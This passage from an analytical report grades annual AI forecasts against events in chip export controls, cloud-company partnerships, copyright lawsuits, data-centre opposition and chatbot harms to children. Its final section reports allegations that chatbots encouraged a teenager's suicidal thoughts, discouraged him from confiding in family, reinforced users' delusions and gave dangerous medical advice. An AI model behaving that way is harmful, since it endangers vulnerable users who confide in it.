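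None of the annual reports forecast that a government would cut off access to a commercial model. In April 2023, Kak and Myers West warned that politicians were coming to see AI companies as strategic assets, as the June letter confirms. But they expected such assets to be supported by governments and "never restrained", and the letter shut down a leading American company's best products for more than two weeks. The AI Now Institute points out that its 2019 report had already noted the spread of talk about an "AI arms race", but that remark did not mention what governments might control.

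Benaich forecast in 2025 that some countries would adopt "AI neutrality" as a foreign policy because they could not build their own AI, and later marked the forecast a miss. In *State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) argued that the June episode had made the rest of the world's dependence on the US "concrete". He wants Europe to have enough of its own AI to keep essential work running through a cutoff. The argument is reasonable, but he also invests in European AI companies, which would gain from such a policy.

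### Nvidia's failed purchase of Arm

Nvidia agreed in September 2020 to buy Arm, a British company whose chip designs run in almost every smartphone, for $40 billion. Arm licenses its designs to several of Nvidia's rivals, which feared that Nvidia would favour itself. Within weeks, Benaich's team forecast that the purchase would not go through. The FTC sued to stop it in December 2021, and British and EU authorities opened in-depth investigations. Nvidia abandoned the deal in February 2022, citing regulatory challenges.

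The forecast was right, but the team marked it correct too early. It did so in October 2021, explaining that Nvidia had not completed the purchase by the deadline and that regulators were still investigating. Nvidia had said from the start that the purchase would take about 18 months, until roughly March 2022, so a deal that later succeeded would also have been unfinished and under investigation in October 2021. The deal's collapse in February 2022 is much better evidence that the forecast was right.

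### What the Microsoft and OpenAI inquiries concluded

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and much more later, supplied computing power and received special access to the models, but never bought the company. *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*, from the British think tank Common Wealth, describes OpenAI as a Microsoft "satellite" from that first investment onwards. Merger law is designed for purchases, so it was unclear whether regulators could review this kind of influence.

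In October 2023 Benaich's team forecast that the FTC or Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) would investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. On 8 December the CMA asked for comments on the partnership. That request is the reference event for market power. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. The CMA acted after OpenAI's board had dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman in November, when Microsoft played a visible part. The forecast came out five weeks before that crisis, so the team can't have relied on it.

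The team marked the forecast a hit because both regulators were "investigating the partnership". That was true only in the everyday sense of the word. The CMA had only asked whether it was entitled to investigate, and the FTC was conducting a study that could not by itself lead to penalties. In March 2025 the CMA decided that the partnership did not qualify for an investigation under merger law. It found that Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI's commercial policy since 2019 and had not gained full control since then. British law normally gives the CMA about four months to review a deal once it is public, so it was far too late to review influence that began in 2019.

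The CMA reached similar decisions on Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. In their January 2025 study, FTC staff warned that such partnerships could limit other companies' access to computing power and skilled staff, make it harder for AI developers to switch cloud providers, and give the investors sensitive information. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

The inquiries had little direct effect. Microsoft gave up its non-voting seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, probably partly because regulators were examining the partnership. The companies also loosened their agreement, mainly because OpenAI needed more computing capacity than Microsoft wanted to build. OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, leaving Microsoft with about 27% of the company and no right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing contracts. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's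 cloud services.

### AI Now on the power of the cloud companies

Kak and Myers West's 2023 report, subtitled *Confronting Tech Power*, came out eight months before the CMA's first step. They argued that a few companies owned the data and computing that AI depends on. They described start-ups as "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech" that rented the large companies' servers and usually hoped to sell the business to one of them. One of their examples was Microsoft, which had reportedly threatened to cut off customers who used its Bing search data to build competing AI products.

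Their account of the problem was better than the investor's one-line forecast because it explained why a partnership could matter even without a takeover. They were right that start-ups would depend on large cloud companies, but they underestimated how large some start-ups could become. Benaich puts the combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion by late summer 2026, and both rank ahead of Microsoft, Amazon and Meta at the frontier. But both still need computing from the large cloud companies, which own shares in them.

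The barnacle description fits some smaller firms better. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, Amazon did the same with Adept, and Google rehired the founders of Character.AI. Each also paid to license the start-up's technology, so the deals achieved much of what a purchase would have. The CMA treated the Inflection deal as a merger and cleared it.

The evidence more strongly supports a later argument by the AI Now Institute that companies selling cloud computing are best placed to profit from AI, because developers need ever more computing to train models and answer users. This holds whichever developer is ahead. Much of the money goes to Nvidia, since the cloud companies fill their data centres with its chips. Benaich calls Nvidia the "central bank for AI" and notes that countries trying to build independent AI keep buying from it.

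Kak and Myers West asked for stricter merger rules, and the FTC and the Justice Department issued tougher guidelines in December 2023. The agencies had begun work on them before the report came out, while Kak and Myers West were still advising the FTC, so the guidelines are weak evidence of the report's influence. Ferguson kept the guidelines when he took over the FTC in 2025. The report also called on Congress to pass a package of antitrust bills aimed at technology companies. The bills had failed in the previous Congress and have not become law since.

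### The licence that Shutterstock had already sold

In October 2022 the team forecast that a major site for user-generated content, "e.g. Reddit", would negotiate a commercial settlement with an AI start-up for training on its users' material. A year later the team counted the forecast as correct because Shutterstock had signed a six-year agreement to license images, video, music and descriptions to OpenAI.

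Shutterstock is a poor match for the forecast. Its contributors upload stock photographs to earn money, while Reddit users write to one another for free and never expected their posts to be sold. The word "settlement" also suggests a dispute, and Shutterstock had none with OpenAI. It had been licensing data to OpenAI since 2021, and Altman said this data was important in training the image generator DALL-E. The 2023 agreement extended that arrangement, which predated the forecast.

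The scorecard credits the forecast for the wrong event, and a grade of "partial" would be fairer. The forecast came true almost word for word in May 2024, seven months after its deadline, when Reddit agreed to let OpenAI use its posts. Reddit had also made a deal with Google that February, reportedly worth $60 million a year. A reader in June 2024 would have found the 2022 report a very good guide to what was happening.

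### The authors' settlement

In 2024 the team forecast that frontier laboratories would make "meaningful changes to data collection practices after cases begin reaching trial". It marked the forecast correct in October 2025, citing Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and OpenAI's paid agreements with publishers.

The authors had sued Anthropic in August 2024. The following June, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, the part of American copyright law that permits some copying without consent, but that this did not excuse Anthropic for downloading millions of pirated books to keep in a permanent library. He allowed the authors to sue on behalf of others and set a trial over the pirated copies for December 2025. At the legal maximum of $150,000 per work, losing a case over some 480,000 books could have cost Anthropic more than $70 billion. It settled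 in the summer of 2025 for a little over $3,000 a book and agreed to destroy the pirated files.

The case never reached trial, and when the team marked the forecast, no American jury had heard a copyright case about training a generative model. The settlement dealt with past copying and gave Anthropic no licence for the future. Court records show that Anthropic had already changed its main practice in 2024, before it was sued, when it began buying printed books in bulk and scanning them. OpenAI's agreements with publishers began in 2023. The threat of lawsuits probably encouraged both companies to pay for more of their data, so the forecast was right about the direction. But the changes started before the forecast was published and before any trial, so this is another partial.

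### Where the copyright cases stand

The reference event for training data is the class action that three artists brought in January 2023 against Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt over image generators. Getty Images sued Stability in London the same week. Thomson Reuters had sued a small legal search company, Ross Intelligence, in 2020, but that case attracted little notice outside the legal profession. The best-known suit came in December 2023, when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft.

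Judges have disagreed on the main question of whether training harms the market for the original works. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided for Meta in another case brought by authors, but only because they had argued it badly. He thought that training without permission would often be illegal, since a model can flood the market with competing books. The judge in the Ross case had rejected fair use in February 2025, partly because Ross was building a direct competitor to Thomson Reuters, but Ross's software did not generate text, so the ruling is less relevant to chatbots. In the *New York Times* case, a judge allowed the main copyright claims to proceed in 2025.

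European courts have looked more closely at whether a model contains copies. In November 2025 the High Court in London largely rejected Getty's case against Stability AI, reasoning that a model that doesn't store the pictures is not an infringing copy. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it could not show that Stability had trained the model in Britain. A week later a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI, finding that its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them. The two rulings can be reconciled because the German judges had evidence of nearly exact output.

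### AI Now's call to trace the data

In December 2018, Whittaker and colleagues recommended that companies account for the "full stack supply chain" of an AI system, meaning the origins and use of its training data, its test data, models and other components, and the labour and energy behind it. In its 2019 report, the AI Now Institute asked researchers to document where their models and data came from, using standard forms such as "datasheets", which record who collected a dataset, how and for what purpose.

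AI Now wanted training data disclosed for the sake of accountability. Auditors who can't see the data can't tell why a system makes biased decisions, or whether its makers underpaid the workers who labelled the examples. The 2018 recommendation did not mention novelists, newspapers or photographers whose work companies might copy without paying, but writers' later lawsuits depended on the same information. No law required Anthropic to publish a list of its training data, so writers learned about its pirated library largely through court-ordered disclosure and investigative reporting.

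AI Now returned to the subject in 2023, after the first lawsuits. Kak and Myers West pointed out that OpenAI had refused to describe GPT-4's training data, citing competition and safety, and they asked for compulsory documentation. The EU has since adopted a version of this, and from August 2025 developers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content, using an official template. California has required similar summaries since January 2026. The summaries describe collections of data in broad terms, so a novelist usually can't tell from them whether a particular book was included.

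### Commercial attention and its limits

The team marked four of the five forecasts examined here as hits, a rate of 80% compared with 48% for its whole scorecard. If the chip forecast and the two about training data are all counted as partials, the rate falls to 40%, or to 70% with half credit for partials. Five forecasts are too few to judge accuracy firmly, but they show clearly what the team was paying attention to.

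Benaich invests in start-ups, which explains much of that attention. A chip shortage, a blocked takeover or having to pay for training data is more likely to reduce the value of those companies than a wrongful arrest in Detroit is. His commercial interest does not make his forecasts accurate, though. His strict hit rate is lowest on investment, at 25%.

The competition forecasts were easier to make than most because they concerned known deals. The Arm purchase was already public, with a list of regulators who had to approve it, and Microsoft's investment in OpenAI had been in the news for months. The team had to judge only how officials would react. It had no such deal to go on when it made the chip forecast. Benaich's co-author in 2018, Ian Hogarth, published an essay that same month arguing that states would compete for control of AI, and this interest in national power explains the forecast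 better than anything in a start-up's accounts.

Because AI Now asked who controlled the data and computing, it gave a fuller account of the cloud deals, but it made no dated forecast. Neither AI Now nor the investor fully foresaw the copyright fight. The investor expected websites to sell their users' material, and AI Now wanted training data documented, but the first to sue were mostly artists and authors.

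The table's benchmarks are the October 2022 export controls for chips, the CMA's December 2023 request for comments for market power, and the January 2023 lawsuits for training data.

| Report | First specific mention | Lead time | Grade | Fate of recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report: chips | June 2018 | 4 years 3 months | Foresaw, though marked a miss in 2019 | None made |
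| State of AI Report: AI partnerships | October 2023 | 2 months | Partly foresaw | None made |
| State of AI Report: training data | October 2022 | 3 months | Partly foresaw: licensing, not lawsuits | None made |
| AI Now: chips | "Arms race" rhetoric only, December 2019 | None | Silent on export controls | None made |
| AI Now: market power | April 2023 | 8 months | Partly foresaw | Tougher US merger guidelines, already under way; antitrust bills not passed; partnerships left in place |
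| AI Now: training data | December 2018 | 4 years 1 month | Partly foresaw: undocumented data, but not copyright | Summaries of training content required in the EU from 2025 and California from 2026 |
| AI Index | No specific warning | None | Silent | None made |
| AI100 (2016 and 2021 panels) | No specific warning | None | Silent | None made |
| Gartner | No specific warning | None | Silent | None made |
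| Forrester | None among the predictions it has reviewed | None | Silent | None made |

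## Data centres, energy and local opposition

The computing power that AI companies rent comes from data centres, large buildings full of servers that need electricity and often water for cooling. AI Now was worried about their energy use as early as 2018, mainly because of the climate. The people who led the opposition to data centres in 2025 and 2026 were mostly worried about their own power bills, water and land.

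### AI Now's climate warnings

In December 2018, Whittaker and colleagues asked companies to account for AI's supply chain, including its energy use. Their report lists data centres among the things AI needs, between programming interfaces and fibre networks. Their main example was an essay by Crawford and Vladan Joler, who traced one Amazon Echo speaker from lithium mining in Bolivia to electronic waste dumps in Ghana, Pakistan and China. In that account, people in poorer countries bear the harm from gadgets that people in richer ones enjoy, which would not have led readers to expect protests against data centres in Ohio.

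A year later the AI Now Institute recommended that governments require large AI providers to disclose the climate impact of developing AI, as they already did for carmakers and airlines. Developers would also learn the climate impact of the computing they used. Companies would have to report emissions separately from offsets, which are payments for cuts made elsewhere.

AI Now also recommended adding climate, health and geographical displacement to algorithmic impact assessments. Of these, health and displacement are closest to residents' later complaints. These assessments examine software, though, and an agency that buys software to manage benefits seldom knows which data centre will run it. Environmental impact statements, on which AI Now modelled its procedure, would suit data centres better. But federal law requires them mainly for projects that a federal agency builds, funds or permits,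 so many private data centres need only state and local approval.

The evidence was thin in 2019. That June, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst estimated that one large automated search for a better language model could emit as much carbon as five cars over their lifetimes. Google researchers later put the figure about 88 times lower, because the Amherst team had guessed at the hardware and misunderstood the search method. Google had an interest in a low number, but it also had the data, and an error that large is a good reason for companies to publish theirs.

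A sceptic could also have cited a 2020 study in *Science*, which found that the world's data centres used only about 6% more electricity in 2018 than in 2010 while doing more than six times as much computing. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that US data centres then more than doubled their electricity use, from 76 terawatt-hours in 2018 to 176 in 2023, when they used about 4.4% of the country's electricity.

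### What the other reports measured

The 2019 AI Index charted the computing used in the largest training runs, which had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. This was an early sign of rising energy demand, though the chart measured calculations rather than electricity use. Industry reports concentrated on environmental savings. A 2019 PwC study commissioned by Microsoft estimated that AI could cut the world's greenhouse gas emissions by up to 4% by 2030.

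In April 2023 the AI Index listed environmental harm among its main findings, citing an estimate that training one language model, BLOOM, had emitted 25 times as much carbon as one passenger's one-way flight from New York to San Francisco. Gartner came closer to anticipating the later dispute in November 2024, when it forecast that power shortages would restrict 40% of AI data centres by 2027 and that electricity prices would rise. It treated this as a supply problem for its clients and did not predict that voters would block data centres.

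By 2026 the estimates were much larger. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, put the power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, about what the state of New York needs at peak demand. Training xAI's Grok 4 emitted an estimated 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, as much as 17,000 cars emit in a year. Lynch also compared AI's power demand with the electricity consumption of Switzerland or Austria, which is roughly 60 to 70 terawatt-hours a year. However, 29.6 gigawatts running non-stop would use about 259 terawatt-hours. Data centres don't run at full capacity all year, which explains part of the gap, but the two comparisons probably also rest on different estimates. Outsiders were still estimating the totals seven years after AI Now asked for disclosure.

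### Forrester's emissions forecast

Forrester correctly forecast that the largest cloud companies would miss their carbon targets, but wrongly forecast that they would cut their emissions in 2025. Under Benaich's rules, the forecast would probably have counted as partly correct.

Forrester's explanation was that the companies had taken steps to slow their emissions but had put more effort into building data centres. If a company uses 25% more electricity and each unit emits 15% less carbon, its emissions from electricity still rise by about 6% (1.25 × 0.85 ≈ 1.06). The concrete, steel and chips for new buildings add further emissions. Forrester was right that the companies were trying to become cleaner but underestimated how fast they would grow.

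The evidence that the forecast was wrong is weaker than it looks. Forrester reviewed it in October 2025, before full-year figures were available. The only hard figure in its review, a 65% rise in Google's emissions, covers 2019 to 2024. Google reported a 51% rise over those years. The higher figure matches one from the Kairos Fellowship, a campaign group, and the gap appears to come mostly from how emissions are counted. Google subtracts clean electricity it has bought, even when its data centres draw on a dirtier local grid. AI Now had wanted companies to report emissions separately from offsets to avoid this kind of dispute.

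Governments have adopted parts of the disclosure idea. Since 2024 the EU has required data centres above 500 kilowatts to report their energy and water use, but it publishes only national and EU-wide totals. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to document the models' energy consumption and give it to regulators on request, but not to publish it. A 2023 California law requires large companies to report their emissions from 2026, but only for the whole company, so nobody can separate out AI's share. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a national climate disclosure rule in 2024 and stopped defending it in court a year later. AI Now asked for a public figure for AI's climate impact at each large provider, and none of these rules requires one.

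### How the fight arrived

Local opposition to data centres began long before the AI boom. In 2014, residents of Haymarket, Virginia, began opposing a high-voltage line for an Amazon data centre. The best-known count of such disputes comes from Data Center Watch, run by the AI security firm 10a Labs, and covers projects that developers cancelled or postponed amid local opposition.

| Period | Value of projects blocked or delayed | Number of projects |
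|---|---|---|
| About two years to early 2025 | $64 billion | not given here |
| April to June 2025 | $98 billion | not given here |
| All of 2025 | $156 billion | not given here |
| January to March 2026 | about $130 billion | at least 75 |
| April to June 2026 | nearly $68 billion | at least 45 |

The reference event for this case is the first quarter of 2026. The earliest count cited here, Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, found 142 opposition groups in 24 states. According to Fortune (2026), the number of active groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* puts them in 49 states and says the opposition had reached "effective national scale". State legislators filed more than 300 data-centre bills in the first six weeks of 2026, and members of both parties proposed statewide moratoriums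 in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban.

The second quarter of 2025 is a reasonable alternative, because the value of data centre projects blocked or delayed in those three months exceeded the total for all earlier quarters since 2023. But the opposition was not yet a national movement.

Data Center Watch's totals call for some caution because it sells its reports, one of them for $2,500, and clients have more reason to buy if opposition looks dangerous. The totals measure developers' planned spending, and a delay may be short. In the earliest count, $46 billion of the $64 billion was delayed and only $18 billion was blocked.

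The drop in the second quarter of 2026, which TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports, doesn't necessarily mean that opposition was weakening either. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes governments that now restrict data centres before anyone proposes one, and a project that is never proposed can't be counted as blocked. New York had started the first statewide moratorium on new "hyperscale" data centres, the very largest kind, and Cleveland had paused new standalone ones. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports that developers have started to fight back with lawsuits.

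Public opinion also turned against the industry. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reported that 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area in March 2026, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Only 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. The Annenberg Public Policy Center measured opposition to data centres at 49% that spring and 61% by July. The two spring figures differ by 22 points, probably because the pollsters used different wording and answer options, so the rise in Annenberg's own series is more informative than either pollster's level.

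### Bills, water and land

Power bills became an issue because American utilities that build lines or power stations for a large new customer can usually spread part of the cost over everyone they serve. A resident quoted by Fortune said the cost of such improvements "doesn't go to the developer" but to the utility's customers.

Wholesale markets can also raise bills. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Ohio, pays power stations to be available at peak times. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day to $270 for the year beginning June 2025, and the market's independent monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the cost to data centres. Data centres don't always raise prices, though. A study by Lawrence Berkeley and the consultancy Brattle found that until 2024, states where demand grew faster tended to have smaller price increases,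 because utilities could spread their fixed costs over more sales.

In April, Gallup asked opponents of data centres an open question about their reasons. Half mentioned the resources the centres use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth raised quality-of-life concerns such as traffic or losing the land for other uses, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as utility bills. Supporters mostly expected jobs.

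These answers suggest that the revolt may not have been mainly about bills. Among people worried about the quality of the environment, 78% opposed a local data centre, compared with 52% of those who weren't. The gap between people who worried about the cost and availability of energy and those who didn't was only 8 points. Environmental concern strongly predicted opposition, but people mostly described local concerns about wells, air and noise. Some who mentioned energy use may also have been thinking of carbon emissions.

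AI Now correctly foresaw that AI would need enormous amounts of energy, but it expected the objections to come from people concerned about the climate. Carbon emissions do the same damage wherever they occur, while noise, water use and a new power line affect one county, whose residents can often influence the zoning decision. The disclosure that AI Now proposed would not have told those residents how much water a site would take or who would pay for its power line. Even a data centre running entirely on solar power would still need land. The concerns about health and displacement that AI Now raised in 2019 better anticipated the local opposition. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, connects the 2026 results to a fight that Black environmental organisers had waged for years.

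### Did the opposition sway elections?

In October 2025 the State of AI Report forecast that "Datacenter NIMBYism" (from "not in my backyard") would take the US by storm and sway certain 2026 midterm or governors' elections. The report's team graded the forecast partially correct before the vote but lists it among "The Calls We Got Right".

On 3 November 2026, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved 27 measures against data centres, including five full bans and twelve partial ones, and rejected 13 in favour of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement. All six earlier local votes in 2026 had also favoured limits.

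These results don't represent the country, because such measures mostly get onto the ballot where a project is pending and opponents have organised. Of the 41 measures on Bonatesta's list, 21 were in Ohio and nine were non-binding. The results are strong evidence for the first half of the forecast but weak evidence for the second, in which Benaich's team predicted an effect on elections for office. Voters' views of data centres will naturally decide a referendum on them, even if those views have little effect on how people vote for candidates.

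The evidence is mixed. Heatmap News' *If This Was a Data Center Election, Data Centers Lost* (2026) points to Keisha Lance Bottoms, who won the race for governor of Georgia after calling for a statewide pause, and to two Democrats who focused on data centres and took Republican House seats in Pennsylvania. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews unseated a Republican senator whom her ads had called "Data Center Darline". Aronoff's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (2026) argues that data centres contributed to a surprise win in New Jersey's second district. An early sign came in November 2025, a month after the forecast, when Democrats won two seats on the Georgia commission that regulates power rates after campaigning on rising bills.

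Democrats won nearly everywhere in 2026, including places where data centres were a minor issue, so a list of winners is weak evidence that the issue swayed voters. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by publication had records favouring faster AI adoption. That share needs to be compared with the share among Republicans who kept their seats, because Newsweek's own ratings show that Republicans in general favour data centres far more than Democrats do.

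How much data centres mattered to voters depended on the question. In an NBC poll in October, 3% named AI data centres as the country's most important issue, while in exit polls more than half of voters called them at least a major factor in their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most opponents of data centres backed Democrats. Most Republican voters also opposed a new data centre near them but still voted mainly for Republicans, so for them the issue did not outweigh party loyalty.

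Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an analysis in which Democrats who emphasised data centres in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't, possibly because candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, which made it harder for Democrats to stand out. Campaigns may also have run the ads mostly in difficult races.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI decided votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. In *How will Georgia's data center deluge fare after midterm elections?* (Hansen, 2026), the head of a Georgia conservation group said that anger about data centres was a proxy for anger about the cost of living. If so, data centres gave voters something specific to blame for high prices, and their effect on votes is almost impossible to separate from the effect of the prices.

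The forecast should keep its partial mark. Opposition probably tipped at least one close race among the hundreds held that day, but nobody has shown which one, and "certain" elections is too vague to settle the matter. The forecast was still more useful than its mark suggests, because it predicted 13 months before the vote that data centres would become an election issue, which no other series in this comparison did. The election may also affect the industry more than data centres affected the results. Hashim reports a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US capacity.

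The lead times in the table run to March 2026, the end of the reference quarter. If the reference quarter were April to June 2025, the State of AI Report's forecast would have no lead time, because it came out after that quarter ended.

| Report | First specific mention | Lead time | Grade | Fate of recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now | December 2018, as an environmental cost of AI | 7 years 3 months | Partly foresaw: energy use, but not the local revolt | EU reporting rules, with little made public; no US national rule |
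| State of AI Report | October 2025 | 5 months | Partly foresaw | None made |
| AI Index | April 2023, on emissions from training | 2 years 11 months | Partly foresaw: emissions only | None made |
| Gartner | November 2024, on power shortages | 1 year 4 months | Partly foresaw: scarce and costly power, but not opposition | None assessed |
| Forrester | 2024, on cloud companies' emissions | More than a year | Wrong on emissions; silent on local opposition | None made |
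| AI100 (2016 and 2021 panels) | No warning of a fight over data centres | None | Silent | None made |

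## Chatbots, children and emotional dependence

Teenagers talk to chatbots in private, and some of the parents who have sued AI companies say they read the conversations only after their child had died. The lawsuits concern companion chatbots and general assistants. Companion chatbots play a friend, partner or confidant, often as a fictional character. General assistants such as ChatGPT have wider uses, but some people confide in them in the same way.

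### The lawsuits

The reference event is a lawsuit that Megan Garcia filed in federal court in Florida in October 2024, the first US case over a teenager's death after conversations with a chatbot. Her son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February, aged 14. For about ten months he had talked to chatbots on Character.AI, mainly one that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia alleged that the company had designed its product to make children emotionally dependent and had released it without proper safeguards. Character.AI expressed its condolences and added a message directing users who mention self-harm to a helpline. Garcia also sued Google because it had rehired Character.AI's founders. Google said it had no part in designing or running the app.

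Character.AI argued that its chatbots' words were constitutionally protected speech. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept this at that early stage and let most of the case proceed. Other families also sued. In November 2025 the company stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether a chatbot had contributed to a death.

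Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI replied in court that he had evaded its safeguards, in breach of its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. But on the day of the suit, the company had conceded in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which people who grow attached to a chatbot tend to have.

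Seven more suits followed in November 2025, some on behalf of adults who said ChatGPT had fed their delusions. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes how a chatbot can do this by agreeing with grandiose or paranoid ideas.

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, four months after Florida did. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

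A legal claim about how a company presented its product depends mainly on what the company told the public, so the states can partly avoid the hardest question in the families' cases, whether a chatbot caused a particular death. AI Now had recommended this truth-in-advertising approach, though not with companion chatbots in mind.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy two days before the states sued OpenAI. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) links the bankruptcy to the lawsuits over minors' deaths. TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) that 42 attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. It says the service will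 continue and user data will move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

### Laws on companion chatbots

New York passed the first state law on companion chatbots, which took effect in November 2025. Operators must have a procedure for recognising signs of suicidal thinking and referring users to crisis services, and must regularly remind users that they are not talking to a person. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, has similar rules and adds protections for minors, including reminders to take a break. It also lets people injured by a violation sue the operator.

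California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill on the day he signed that one. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or other listed dangers. Newsom said it might end up banning minors from using such tools altogether. The vetoed bill's supporters wanted companies to establish that a product was safe before children used it, whereas the law he signed mostly sets out how companies must respond once a child is at risk.

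Virginia's legislature sent two chatbot bills, one specifically on minors, to its commission on technology and science (JCOTS) for study. The commission's *Supplementary Report* (2026) advises legislators to address design features rather than content. This has a legal advantage because American courts protect speech more strongly than product design. It also fits the families' complaints, which are as much about how chatbots keep users talking as about any single reply.

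No common standard exists yet for how a general chatbot should answer a suicidal user. Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings AI companies together with researchers and campaigners. Its *AI & Human Connection* describes guidance it is developing after a workshop in March 2026.

### How common the harm is

Nobody has a reliable figure for how many people chatbots have harmed. The most cited numbers come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that about the same share showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Guardian's *Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions* (2026) repeats this second figure. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so each share was about 1.2 million people.

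These numbers show that many people in distress talk to ChatGPT, but they don't show that it made them worse. About one American adult in 20 reports serious suicidal thoughts in a given year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will reach many people in crisis. OpenAI also counted the cases itself, using its own definitions.

Surveys of children measure use more than harm. Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, found in 2025 that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) reports the psychologist Mitch Prinstein's survey of more than 2,000 middle schoolers in one state. More than half used chatbots, and about two to four in every classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. Some of those children might have been isolated without a chatbot, so the survey identifies a group at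 risk but not the cause of that risk.

Research on adults has the same difficulty. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, led by Yutong Zhang of Stanford, in which the people who confided most in AI companions had the lowest well-being. The link was strongest among those with the fewest people to talk to. But unhappiness may lead people to confide more. In *All the Lonely People* (Garofalo and Vecchione, 2025), people who used chatbots for companionship were asked when they turned to them, and usually answered "When I'm alone". Other experiments found that talking to a companion relieves loneliness for a while, which is compatible with Zhang's finding if the relief does not last.

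A randomised trial gives better evidence of cause. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (a coefficient of −0.10, p = 0.03), met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the two-week group started using AI again. Participants had mostly used AI for practical tasks, and some said that without it they had asked other people for help.

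The effect is small, participants knew which group they were in, and they rated their own loneliness. The trial also provides no evidence about suicide. But it suggests that a chatbot can reduce human contact without acting as a companion. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages dealt with relationships or personal reflection, so studies limited to companions would miss most chatbot use.

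The evidence on severe harm consists mainly of individual cases. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) reports that chatbots frequently reinforced delusional users' beliefs. The researchers chose users who already had delusions, so the study cannot show how common such users are. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (Dupré, 2026) reports that a later paper links extensive use to psychological harm and suicide. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, found that more Americans think chatbots hurt people seeking social or mental health support than think they help, but this measures only opinion.

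On this evidence, heavy chatbot use probably makes some people lonelier, and it is plausible that chatbots have contributed to some deaths. The size of either effect among children is unknown.

### What the annual reports contain

AI Now's December 2018 report contains nothing on companion chatbots, loneliness, suicide or self-harm. It discusses Alexa and Siri as devices that might detect users' emotions for marketers. Its examples involving children all concern institutions or their suppliers acting on children, rather than a child choosing to talk to a machine at home. Los Angeles County had adopted a system for predicting danger to children, and reviewed it only after the death of a child whom it had failed to flag. Boston had used software to assign school places and had planned to use it to set school hours. The education company Pearson had inserted psychological messages into learning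 software to test how 9,000 students would respond, without telling them, their parents or their teachers.

The 2016 AI100 panel named "diminishing interpersonal interactions" as a risk in entertainment in its overview. This fits the results of the 2026 trial surprisingly well, but it is too general to count as a specific mention.

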